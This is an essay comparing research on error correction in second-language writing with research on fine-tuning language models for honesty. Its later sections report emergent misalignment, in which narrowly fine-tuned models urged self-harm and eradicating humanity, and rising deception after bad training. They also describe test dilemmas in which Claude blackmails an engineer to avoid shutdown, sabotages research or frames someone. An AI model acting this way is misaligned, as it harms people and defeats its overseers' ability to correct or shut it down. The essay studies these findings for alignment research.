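Truscott finds further support in two meta-analyses by researchers who think that correction works. Studies in which students received more correction, over longer periods, found smaller effects. If correction taught people to write accurately, one would expect larger effects. He thinks this is because the short experiments used artificial tasks, often with the same exercise in training and testing, while the long ones looked at real classes. But the long and short studies differ in their tests and settings as well as in the amount of correction, so the comparison cannot show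 that more correction teaches less.

### A null result from Japan

McGrath (2021), in *The Effects of Written Corrective Feedback on Japanese EFL Students' Writing*, tried to separate the effect of correction from that of teaching. He paid 30 undergraduates to take part, all of whom had finished their English courses and were taking no others. One group received direct corrections of all their errors, one received a code marking each error, and one received no feedback. Every student wrote four essays over two months, on what makes a good parent, student, friend and teacher. They spent 15 minutes revising each of the first two, using any feedback they had received. The figures are errors per ten words.

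| Group | First essay | Third essay, after two revisions | Fourth essay, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Error codes | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Direct corrections | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.39 |

No group improved significantly, and neither kind of feedback led to more improvement than the control group's. McGrath suggested that the gains in other studies might come from exposure to English during a course. This explanation is hard to reconcile with experiments in which the control group attended the same classes, and he accepted that control groups had probably reduced the problem.

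The groups had only about ten students each. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a simple comparison of two groups needs around 64 students in each. With ten in each, the chance is below one in five. In the fourth essay, the students who had received codes were ahead of the control group by 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.35. The data are therefore compatible with moderate harm, no effect or a large benefit. (The same group had been ahead by 0.35 before any feedback, so even the 0.42 is probably not the effect of the codes.)

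McGrath argued that the small sample mattered little because so many of his effect sizes were close to zero. But they all came from the same 30 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. He also warned against abandoning correction because of his results.

Truscott's argument about the burden of proof has the same limitation. Correction takes teachers many hours, and a school that is unsure whether it works might reasonably stop doing it until somebody shows that it does. But to conclude that correction has no effect, we would need studies large enough to have detected one.

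### Truscott's position in 2021

In 2021, Truscott told Mohebbi that his 1996 article needed no substantive changes. None of the positive studies since had persuaded him, and he saw the field as "in the grip of a kind of groupthink". Other researchers thought the argument was nearly settled in favor of correction. Falhasiri (2021) wrote in *Is Less Really More?* that the controversy over effectiveness had largely settled and that researchers had moved on to how best to correct.

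Truscott's one concession is that researchers should look for special, limited uses of correction, especially types of error that respond to it. Van Beuningen reports that Truscott had earlier suggested correction may work for simple errors that a learner can treat as separate items, such as misspellings, but will fail for errors that belong to a complex system. A student can learn that "recieve" is wrong without learning anything else about English. In its narrow form, his view is that correction can fix an item but does not change the system that produced it.

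### The same argument about models

An invented citation looks like a separate item, while honesty is more like a system. Truscott's prediction can be applied to models as a hypothesis that a corrected model will do well on tests that resemble the corrections and poorly on others. His explanation does not apply, because models have no fixed order of acquisition for corrections to follow and no obvious equivalent of the division between explicit and implicit knowledge.

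For a model, the reason is that training rewards any rule that fits the corrected cases. At least three rules would fit corrected citations like the one in the nap answer.

| Rule | A question about coffee, where the model knows no study | A question where the model knows a real study | A report on six completed checks out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never write a surname followed by a year | It invents no reference in that form | It leaves the study out | It may report ten |
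| Say that it has no study whenever a user asks about research | It invents no reference | It denies knowing of one | It may report ten |
| Never present anything made up as fact | It invents no reference | It cites the study | It reports six |

The first two rules depend on surface features, properties of the wording or topic that happen to accompany the correction. The second would even make the model less honest, because it would generate denials about studies it can describe accurately.

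Including answers in which the annotator left a real reference alone would help exclude the first two rules if the developer used an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the whole answer. It would not help under a loss that counts only the changed words, because the real references are unchanged. Neither loss would affect the report on the program.

### Reward models that learned the wrong rule

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually broad test of what models learn from narrow training. They worked with reward models, which pick the better of two answers and are used by developers to train other models. In each of 69 tests, they tuned a reward model on one kind of task and tried it on another. Random guessing would be right half the time.

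A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, tuned only to judge answers to Python programming problems, picked the better answer to US history questions 84 per cent of the time. Taken alone, this result suggests that the model had learned to recognise good answers in general.

The researchers then built tests in which a good answer differed from a typical one. They tuned the model on a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions. In one simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, and the prompt includes a note that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The model often preferred answers that broke the instruction to earn the money. When the instruction was to give a wrong answer, it still preferred the right one. The tuning also transferred poorly to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception.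 Of these tests, TruthfulQA came closest to testing honesty.

One test deliberately reversed a surface feature, so that the better answer was always the shorter one in the training examples and always the longer one in the test examples. It was one of 15 tests that Clymer and colleagues kept for their benchmark because models did poorly on them after ordinary fine-tuning. Models tuned directly on the new tasks usually came close to full marks, so lack of ability does not explain most of the failures.

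The tuned model often seemed to favour answers that resembled internet text. The researchers compared it with a crude rule that picks whichever answer an untuned model assigns a higher probability. Across all the tests, the tuned model agreed with this rule on 70 per cent of examples and with the correct label on 66 per cent.

Probable answers were usually the better ones in training, but that doesn't seem to explain why the model preferred them. If it did, the model should have relied on probability most where that rule had worked best in training, and the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggested instead, on weak evidence, that a model more readily picks up features that were common in its original training text. If they are right, an annotator could remove every misleading pattern from a set of corrections and the model might still learn the wrong rule, because it favored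 that rule before the corrections.

Methods that work with a model's internal representations did somewhat better than ordinary fine-tuning, but even the best scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest tests. Larger models did no better on the tests designed to expose wrong rules, although the largest had only ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were far weaker than current ones, the experiment tested instruction-following rather than honesty, and nobody corrected spans. The researchers also warned that a reward model's behaviour might not carry over to models that write answers. Still, the experiment establishes that a model trained on one subject, such as programming, can succeed on a very different one, such as history, without having learned the intended rule.

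Later work on models that write answers, such as *Mask-DPO* and *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, has found more transfer than a strict version of Truscott's argument would predict. The exception, which fits his argument, is the model trained only on invented imports. Imports have a fixed form and usually appear at the top of a file, so a rule based on their position or wording might have been enough to fit those examples. Training on varied topics helped in *Mask-DPO*, which is also what one would expect if a model keeps a surface rule mainly when its training examples are too similar to rule it out.

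## The case that correction teaches something more general

In 1999 Dana Ferris, a researcher on second-language writing, published the best-known reply to Truscott. She argued that his conclusion was premature because the students in the studies he had gathered were not comparable and their teachers had corrected in very different ways. She also expected correction to work best on errors covered by a rule, such as those in verb endings and articles, since a student who learns the rule can apply it elsewhere. Truscott's concession covered almost the opposite kind of error, those in separate items, such as misspellings.

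In 2004 Ferris still found the research incomplete and inconsistent. She thought the field had made very little progress, and she did not claim that the evidence already favoured correction. In *Second Language Writing Research and Written Corrective Feedback in SLA* (2010), she suggested that reviews conflicted because some researchers studied the acquisition of grammar and others the quality of students' texts, the same difference in aims that separated her from Truscott.

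### Experiments that met Truscott's demand

Truscott had asked for evidence that correction improved students' new writing, compared with students who received no correction. John Bitchener and his colleagues found such gains in a series of experiments. In the longest, which he published with Ute Knoch in 2010, 52 lower-intermediate learners of English in Auckland wrote five short picture descriptions over ten months. The feedback covered only the use of "a" for first mentions and "the" for later ones.

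One group received direct corrections, a second also received a written explanation of the rule, and a third received corrections with both written and spoken explanations. The fourth group received no feedback on articles. The three corrected groups used articles more accurately than the fourth, both in the text they wrote straight afterwards and in the last text, ten months later. The three kinds of feedback worked about equally well.

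This result is much harder to dismiss than a successful revision, and ten months is a long time for knowledge that Truscott expected to be transient. Truscott returns to his objection to artificial tasks, since almost all experiments of this kind tested students with the exercise used in training. A learner who has practised "a" and "the" on one picture may remember to check her articles when she describes another picture but forget when she writes a letter. A 2008 study by Rod Ellis and colleagues, whose testing Truscott considers more valid than that of the others in this group, found an effect near 0.40, about half the group's average.

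The results of later experiments on articles vary enormously. Schenck (2022), in *How Selection of a Target Feature Impacts Corrective Feedback*, reviews 13 studies of Chinese learners and concludes that the effect of correction depends heavily on the grammatical feature, but two of the studies found very different effects for the same feature. Jiang and Xiao (2014) had 98 junior-college students write stories from a sequence of ten pictures. Direct correction had an effect of 1.47, and correction with an explanation 4.35. Yu and Cheng (2017) had 62 more advanced students in Taiwan write and revise three assignments, then gave them 25-minute writing tests. Correction with an explanation had an effect of 0.03.

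The students, the tasks and the amount of practice all differed, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. But an effect size of 4.35 would put the average corrected student above virtually every uncorrected one, which is more plausible for a short exercise than for command of "a" and "the" in English.

### From 1.16 to about a half

The early meta-analyses disagreed almost as much. Russell and Spada reported an effect size of 1.16, Truscott reported −0.155, and then in 2011 Biber, Nekrasova and Horn reported 0.88 for written correction. Truscott attributes this high figure to the exclusion of studies that compared correction with comments on content, most of which had found no benefit from correction. Excluding them is defensible, though, because they do not isolate the effect of correction.

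In 2011, Kao and Wible separated focused from comprehensive correction. Focused correction had an effect of 0.76 on immediate tests and 0.80 on delayed ones, while comprehensive correction had no reliable effect. *A Research Synthesis of Unfocused Feedback Studies in the L2 Writing Classroom* mentions the usual reservation about this finding, that focused feedback does not resemble real classroom practice. Kang and Han's 2015 analysis found an overall effect of 0.54.

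Brown, Liu and Norouzian (2023), in *Effectiveness of written corrective feedback in developing L2 accuracy*, began with 52 controlled studies. For each study, they subtracted the uncorrected students' improvement from the corrected students' improvement and expressed the difference in standard deviations. They dropped five extreme results, which removed two studies. Their Bayesian method gives a range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true average difference, if the model's assumptions hold. The last column shows the share of uncorrected students who would improve less than the average corrected student.

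| Time of test | Studies | Average effect | 95% interval | Share outgained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 22 | 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.90 | 76% |
| Short term | 25 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.72 | 68% |
| Medium term | 20 | 0.56 | 0.26 to 0.86 | 71% |
| Long term | 12 | 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.79 | 68% |

McGrath's experiment in Japan can serve to turn these figures into mistakes. His students without feedback made 12.8 errors per hundred words in their last essay, and the standard deviation between students was about 6. On that scale, the long-term effect amounts to roughly 2.5 fewer errors per hundred words. An essay of 300 words would contain about 31 errors instead of 38. The interval runs from about 3 fewer errors in the essay to about 13 fewer. (The conversion assumes that students' scores before and after correction correlate at 0.6, the value Brown and colleagues used where a study gave them nothing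 better.)

This improvement is worth having, but most readers of the essay would still notice the errors. Brown and colleagues call the effect moderate, but it is small by the thresholds that Plonsky and Oswald proposed for language research (0.40 for small and 0.70 for medium).

The intervals all exclude zero, which is strong evidence against the claim that correction does nothing for new writing. Five checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, showed no clear sign of it. The long-term figure also weakens the charge of pseudolearning, at least to the extent that pseudolearning fades, but it cannot show that learners' knowledge had become implicit.

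Results vary a good deal around the average. Eight of the original 52 studies had negative average effects, including one of Bitchener's own and the experiment by Truscott and Hsu. Given the spread that Brown and colleagues estimated, we would expect the long-term effect to be zero or negative in about one setting in eight. *Meta Analysis of Second Language Research with Complex Research Designs* points out that language experiments often test several groups on several occasions, and that traditional methods don't account for the dependence between these results. Brown and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the results within each study and assuming a correlation of 0.5 between them, which is reasonable but could be wrong.

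Their breakdown by scope matters most for the question of generality. Focused correction had an average effect of 0.70 (0.46 to 0.94), and comprehensive correction had one of 0.34 (0.10 to 0.59). Contrary to Kao and Wible's result, correction therefore seems to help even when a teacher marks every error, though only about half as much as focused correction does. Nearly all these gains are at the second step of transfer, where students make fewer errors of the corrected type in a new text.

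### Narrow training with broad effects

Some experiments have found much wider transfer than this, but of harmful behavior. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recall that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

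The argument for general honesty is that if training on a few thousand bad answers of one kind can make a model worse at almost everything, training on corrections of one kind might make it better at almost everything. For example, training on corrected citations might also improve the model's report on six completed checks.

Domingues and colleagues tested the spread under stricter conditions. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on each of 13 sets of bad examples, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out any question on the subject of the training. They measured each shift as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become. For example, a model that deceived in half its answers before fine-tuning and shifted by 0.4 would deceive in 70 per cent of them afterwards.

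Deception rose by between 0.33 and 0.64 in seven of the eight models, and it was the largest shift for nine of the 13 sets. Lost knowledge could explain part of the rise, since the test checks whether an answer contradicts a known fact, but separate tests of ability suggest it was not the main cause. The eighth and newest model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed in any respect. It may be more resistant, or the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on its unusual architecture.

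### Why a general change may be easier to learn

A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved well would fit the training examples as well as one that behaved badly in general. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why training favours the broader solution.

Turner and colleagues (2025) first produced the effect in a simpler form by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports. A minimal adjustment to the weights was enough. Soligo and colleagues (2026) then compared a generally harmful model with one that was harmful in a single domain. They could obtain the narrowly harmful model only by adding a penalty for changing its answers in other domains. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports Soligo and colleagues' conclusion that the general solution is much easier to reach,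 as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change to the weights, and stable if its loss stays low when researchers disturb the weights slightly.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that the narrow solution requires the model both to give bad advice and to recognise medical questions, so that it can limit the bad advice to them. The general solution requires only the first ability, and the model may already have most of it. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature resembling a toxic persona, learned from human writing, that strongly predicted emergent misalignment. Training could produce the bad medical answers by strengthening that feature, which also affects other answers. Other researchers favour different explanations, and Domingues and colleagues regard the matter as unresolved.

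For the nap answer, the hypothesis is that learning "don't make things up" takes a smaller change to the model than learning "don't make things up when someone asks for research". Training would favor the general rule if the model already represented inventing things as a single kind of act. If it represented references and progress reports separately, the narrow rule might take the smaller change.

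Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using different schedules for raising and lowering the size of the weight updates. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the training examples better were also more broadly misaligned, and no schedule produced a model that fitted the examples as well while behaving clearly better elsewhere. They tried only a few schedules on one set of examples, so they may have missed a narrow solution.

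The spread is also fairly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured the same trait in others. Sycophancy here means excessive flattery and agreement. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of answers showing the trait in the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share in another subject, the results lay close to

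$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the trait spreads. For most pairs of subjects, models of different families and sizes fell near the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting moved a model along the line without altering the slope much, so a developer's main way to reduce the spread was to teach the trait less well.

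The choice of layers to train made more difference. For unsafe advice, with medicine as the trained subject and do-it-yourself as the other, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50 to 84 per cent, unsafe do-it-yourself answers that started at 10 per cent would reach about 26 per cent with the steeper slope and 18 per cent with the shallower one. Sycophancy spread almost one for one whichever layers the researchers trained.

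Sycophancy is closely related to dishonesty, so this result is encouraging about how easily honesty spreads, but flattery about legal matters and flattery about finance are the same type of failure in different subjects. In terms of the four steps, a slope near one is evidence that correcting citations about naps will help with citations about coffee, but it is little evidence about the six checks.

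### Honesty lost and recovered

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on wrong answers in one field also makes it lie under pressure. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either correct or misaligned answers and then ran parts of the MASK honesty benchmark. On items that ask for facts, the honesty score was 55.1 after training on correct medical answers and 38.0 after training on bad ones. For mathematics, the scores were 56.9 and 34.3. On items that ask for disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics answers raised it.

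They also mixed bad medical answers into ordinary instruction data. When only 1 per cent of the data was bad, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell 25 per cent below its level before any fine-tuning, and Llama's fell 8 per cent. At 2 per cent, the score was 10 per cent lower than the original model's and around 40 per cent lower than that of a model trained only on the ordinary data. Training on the ordinary data alone must therefore have raised the score considerably.

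A larger share of bad answers in the training data did not always make the models more deceptive. On DeceptionBench, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer, Llama deceived in 25.7 per cent of cases after training on ordinary data. The rate was 21.1 per cent when 5 per cent of the answers were bad, 30.6 per cent when 30 per cent were, and 26.7 per cent when half were. Qwen's rate rose more steadily, from 18.9 to 26.3 per cent, as the share of bad answers went from zero to 20 per cent. Small amounts of bad data can clearly matter, but the 25 per cent drop was measured in one model on one test.

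Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that comes closer to correction in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, where "honesty" means a model's readiness to admit ignorance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and the model began to make up answers to unanswerable questions. They then trained it on examples of admitting ignorance, and after just 60 updates to the weights, it had regained much of its earlier readiness to do so.

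To find out what the model had lost, Shi and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity. The probes could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and probes trained on the model before fine-tuning continued to work afterwards. They concluded that the model still recognised the limits of its knowledge but had stopped expressing them. In Corder's terms, its invented answers were closer to mistakes than to errors, and a few examples were enough to restore the right response.

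Their fuller results suggest a less complete recovery. One test mixes questions about real things with questions about concepts that do not exist. Its F1 score is higher when a model declines the unanswerable questions without declining too many others. After the retraining, the score rose from 35 to 68. But the model declined more questions of both kinds, and the gap between its refusal rates on them shrank from 13.8 to 8.9 percentage points. Shi and colleagues obtained a better result, an F1 score of 72 and a gap of 36 points, by resetting selected neurons to their earlier values and then adjusting them.

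A quick recovery can also come from a superficial feature of the examples, such as their length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice until it was broadly misaligned, then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Corrections of false citations may have a similar flaw, because an admission of ignorance is usually shorter than the reference it replaces.

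### From bad examples to good corrections

This evidence doesn't show that good behaviour spreads as far as bad behaviour does. For 12 of their 13 sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained comparison models on good answers to the same prompts. On average these models barely changed, although they had room to improve because the original models had deceived in 46 to 70 per cent of the relevant test answers. If good examples had the opposite effect of bad ones, one might have expected deception to fall noticeably.

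The comparison somewhat understates the effect of corrections. Most of the good answers were probably close to what the models would have written anyway, so training on them would change little. Rao and colleagues observed a similar pattern, with safe advice producing smaller updates than risky advice. An annotator's correction, by contrast, replaces something the model got wrong, so it should have more effect per example.

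If the persona account is right, there is a more fundamental reason to expect training on harmful answers to generalize further than training on corrections. Deliberately harmful medical advice is strong evidence of a malicious speaker, and a malicious speaker behaves badly on other subjects too. "I cannot name a study that I am sure of" is much weaker evidence of an honest speaker, because someone who is careful about references but careless about everything else would write the same sentence. Corrections might generalize further if they were hard to explain except by honesty, for example because the admission was embarrassing or went against the speaker's interests.

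Good examples don't reliably have good effects either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the answers that readers had voted down caused broad misalignment, and training on the highest-voted answers also caused it, to a lesser extent. Some of the damage in these experiments may therefore come from further training itself, which can overwrite a model's earlier training in good behaviour. Correction could not teach general honesty in this way, because there is no reason why forgetting should make a model more honest.

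Some evidence suggests that the benefits of good training can spread. Mukherjee and colleagues cite work by Joshi and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning for truthfulness improved accuracy on subjects outside the training data. However, this result shows greater accuracy across topics, which is not the same as general honesty.

The recovery that Shi and colleagues observed is also limited as evidence because the sixty updates restored a habit the model had learned earlier. Llama's developers had already trained it to admit ignorance, and the probes suggest that most of what it needed to do so had survived. A developer who wants a model to resist pressure to lie may be trying to teach a habit it has never had, and the experiment doesn't show how many corrections that would take. If a model already reports honestly in most situations and fails in a few, the developer's task looks more like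 the one Shi and colleagues solved.

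## Giving the answer, marking the place, or explaining the reason

Truscott and Ferris disagreed about whether correction works. A third view is that the answer depends on what the correction contains, because a writer can learn different things from a crossed-out word, an underlined word and a stated rule. The writer would then carry different lessons over to new writing. The same may be true of models. Two developers could start from the same marked errors and get different results if one trained on bare rewrites and the other on rewrites with reasons.

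### Rival predictions

The usual argument for indirect correction is that it makes the student find the correction herself. When she sees "visit" underlined, she has to ask what is wrong, recall the past tense and apply it, as she will have to do in her next text. Brown (2017), in *The Interaction Between Grammatical Knowledge and Explicitness in L2 Written Corrective Feedback*, reports that many teachers, students and researchers prefer indirect correction for this reason.

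Direct correction removes doubt about the right form. Karim (2013), in *The effects of direct and indirect written corrective feedback*, asked students how they had fixed errors that he had only underlined. One student could not tell what was wrong with a word, found no spelling mistake, and tried a capital letter. The guess was right, but a student who corrects a word by elimination may not learn much about capitalization.

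Explaining the reason for a correction could generalise furthest, since a rule covers sentences the teacher has never seen. But the student has to work out how the abstract rule applies to her own sentence, and she can memorise it without using it.

If the student's own effort matters most, the gains from indirect correction should last longest. If doubt is the main obstacle, direct correction should do better, especially for forms that students cannot find on their own. If students mostly lack rules, explained correction should help most in new sentences.

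### Six classes in the Netherlands

*Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing* (2012) reports one of the largest experiments on these predictions, with results for 268 pupils at four Dutch secondary schools. It tests three of Truscott's claims: that correction may help with other errors but not grammatical ones, that it makes students avoid complex constructions, and that they would gain more from extra writing practice.

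In *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy*, Van Beuningen, De Jong and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment with pupils, most of whom came from Moroccan, Turkish or Surinamese backgrounds but had lived and studied in a Dutch setting from a young age. After a short biology lesson, the pupils wrote about a related topic. The researchers then randomly divided each class into four groups.

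| Group | Second week |
|---|---|
| Direct correction | Researchers corrected every error, and pupils revised the text. |
| Indirect correction | Researchers marked every error with a code, and pupils revised the text. |
| Self-editing | Pupils revised the text without feedback. |
| Writing practice | Pupils wrote another text. |

All the pupils wrote new texts one week and four weeks after the feedback. Both corrected groups improved more than both control groups, in the revision and in the new texts. A single round of comprehensive correction did more for accuracy than the same time spent on practice. The corrected pupils also used sentences as complex and vocabulary as varied as before, so they had not become more accurate by writing more simply.

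Only direct correction improved grammar, such as articles and word endings, in the new texts. Other errors, such as poor word choice, decreased most after indirect correction. Truscott had expected correction to fail for grammar, but here it worked when the pupils saw the right form. At four weeks, the gains from indirect correction were larger than those from direct correction, which fits the prediction that effort makes learning last.

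One plausible explanation is that pupils who hear Dutch all day have already met the right word many times, so marking the error is enough to make them search for it, but searching won't help with a word ending they have never mastered. The experiment did not test this explanation. Van Beuningen and colleagues point out that the results may not hold for students who meet the language only in lessons.

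The codes also complicate the comparison, since Ellis would classify them as explained correction. The experiment cannot show the effect of underlining alone.

### The right form or the rule

An experiment with 151 learners of English at a US state college compared direct correction with explained correction for two verb tenses. One was the simple past, the tense needed in "Last summer I visit my aunt". The researchers matched students by first language and by their ability to infer the grammar of an unknown language, then randomly assigned them to three groups. The direct group saw the correct verb. The explained group saw the error marked with a brief rule beside it, but not the correct form. The control group received comments on content and organisation.

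This happened for two essays, and students had 30 minutes to revise each one. They wrote a third essay shortly after the second revision and a fourth one four weeks later. The figures are a statistical model's estimates of the percentage of verbs that students got right.

| Tense | Group | First essay | Third essay | Fourth essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple past | Direct | 69 | 84 | 82 |
| Simple past | Explained | 80 | 88 | 81 |
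| Simple past | Control | 78 | 79 | 78 |
| Present perfect | Direct | 30 | 51 | 28 |
| Present perfect | Explained | 35 | 55 | 36 |
| Present perfect | Control | 42 | 31 | 35 |

For the simple past, the gain from direct correction lasted and the gain from explanations did not, so the researchers concluded that direct correction was more durable. But the direct group had started 11 points behind the explained group and finished one point ahead, so some of its gain may be catching up. In the fourth essay, the three groups were within four points of each other.

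For the present perfect, both kinds of correction raised accuracy by about 20 points, but both gains had disappeared four weeks later. The researchers suggested that most students already knew the rule for the simple past and only needed to confirm it, while many were not yet ready for the present perfect. Truscott makes a similar argument about readiness.

The effects of explained correction faded quickly, as Shintani and Ellis also found for "a" and "an". Bitchener and Knoch reported gains that lasted ten months, but this is consistent because every corrected group in their experiment saw the right form, with or without a rule. The effects of an explanation may last longer when it is added to the answer than when it replaces the answer.

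The best kind of correction also seemed to depend on the student. For the simple past, students who were good at inferring rules gained more from direct correction, while those who were weak at it gained more from explanations, at least in the short term. A student who can work out a rule from two or three corrected verbs has less need for a teacher to state it.

Brown gave 127 university students in Thailand a grammar test, then corrected six types of error in five rounds, using error codes for one group and the right forms for another. Compared with the control group, the codes had an effect of 0.43 and the right forms 0.28. With about 40 students per group, that difference of 0.15 could easily be chance.

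Prior knowledge of grammar had no clear relationship with improvement across the groups. But when Brown compared students who scored in the top and bottom quarters of the grammar test, direct correction seemed to work better for those who already knew the grammar, whereas Ellis had recommended it for students who cannot correct an error themselves. The subgroups were small and the comparison was an afterthought, but it agrees with the result for the simple past. Direct correction may work best when it reminds students of grammar they partly know.

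### Why the classroom results conflict

Karim and Nassaji, in *The revision and transfer effects of direct and indirect comprehensive corrective feedback*, divided 53 students into four groups. One group had its errors underlined, and another had them underlined with a note such as "wrong tense". Other experiments had mixed these two forms of help. A third group received direct corrections, and a fourth received no feedback. The students wrote and revised three stories, then wrote a fourth two weeks later.

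Corrections helped a great deal in revision but not significantly in new texts. Karim reports that in the first revision, the direct group cut its rate of grammatical errors by 14.0 points, the two underlining groups by about 7, and the control group by 2.5. For the new texts, the total fall in error rate between the first and fourth stories is the sum of the changes from each story to the next.

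| Group | Grammar | Other errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correction | 10.7 | 5.1 | 15.7 |
| Underlining | 7.8 | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| Underlining with a note | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| No correction | 4.1 | 5.9 | 10.0 |

The direct group led the control group by 5.7 points, or about 0.66 standard deviations, which is more than the average effect in the meta-analysis by Brown, Liu and Norouzian. But the groups had only 12 to 14 students each, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.5 standard deviations. An experiment this small would usually miss a real effect of typical size, so its null result is weak evidence that nothing carried over.

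The direct group's lead comes entirely from grammar, as it did in the Dutch schools. The Dutch result for errors outside grammar did not recur. Students whose errors were underlined with a note, which is much like an error code, improved less on those errors than students who received no feedback. Of the 24 students Karim interviewed, 20 thought underlining with a note was the most useful kind of feedback.

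The Dutch participants were multilingual pupils writing in Dutch, the language of their school. Karim took them to be Dutch speakers learning English and suggested that they had done better because the two languages are closely related. Their constant exposure to Dutch, along with the much larger sample, is a more likely explanation.

But exposure cannot explain everything. *Should feedback be direct or indirect?* (2019) describes a university experiment with the same four kinds of group, in which all three corrected groups made significantly fewer errors three weeks later. Uludağ reasonably calls the relative merit of direct and indirect correction contentious. The most consistent finding is that students improve their grammar more when they see the right form, particularly when they already know something about it. The added benefit of a mark or a rule seems to vary with the error, the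 student and what researchers count as "indirect".

### What a reason adds to the loss

The argument for indirect correction does not transfer easily to models. If an annotator highlights Hallam and Reyes and the model writes its own repair, the developer still trains on an original answer and a changed one, just as with direct correction. A student may remember the effort of working out a repair, but working one out affects a model's weights only if the developer trains on text that includes the reasoning behind it.

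By contrast, a reason included in the corrected answer can affect the loss. Suppose the corrected nap answer reads, "I cannot name a study that I am sure of, and a made-up reference would mislead you." A model that has learned to deny having a source and one that has learned never to present inventions as fact might both give the admission a probability of 0.08. But the first might give the reason a probability of 0.05 and the second 0.20, so the second would have a lower loss.

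| Rule the model has learned | Loss on the admission | Loss on the reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny having a source | 2.53 | 3.00 | 5.52 |
| Never present inventions as fact | 2.53 | 1.61 | 4.14 |

Training would favour the broader rule here. It might also produce a model that adds the sentence about misleading people as a stock phrase after every refusal to cite, which would be close to what Truscott called pseudolearning. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether giving reasons helps a model apply a lesson more widely.

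### Refusals, reasons and advice

The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it acts as an agent, using tools such as email to pursue a goal. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In two others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

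The researchers first generated new dilemmas much like those in the test. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave. Training on correct answers worked poorly, lowering the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent even though the examples closely matched the test.

They then generated new answers after adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. The instruction was to think carefully about the model's role, act openly and oppose deception. Before training, they removed the instruction and kept the answers. Fine-tuning on the best set of these answers reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

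Two of their sample transcripts show the difference. In one, written without the extra instruction, an agent that assesses damage to fishing boats reviews its goals at length and rejects sabotaging a rival system in a sentence. In the other, an agent considers altering performance data that make it look bad. It reasons that this would falsify records, and decides to report the unfair measure through proper channels. Both agents behave well, but the second explains far more fully why the alternative would be wrong. (The explanations are part of the visible answer. The researchers had switched off the model's separate private reasoning.)

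The researchers did not hold the rest of each answer constant while adding or removing the reasons, so the added instruction may also have changed other things, such as the range of options an answer covered or how carefully it covered them. The number of examples is an unlikely explanation, because some of the comparisons gave similar results when the researchers cut the sets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each.

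In their most interesting training set, the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, wants to let automated defences do more without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a new limit, explains why people should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

| Training set | Tokens | Misaligned acts |
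|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

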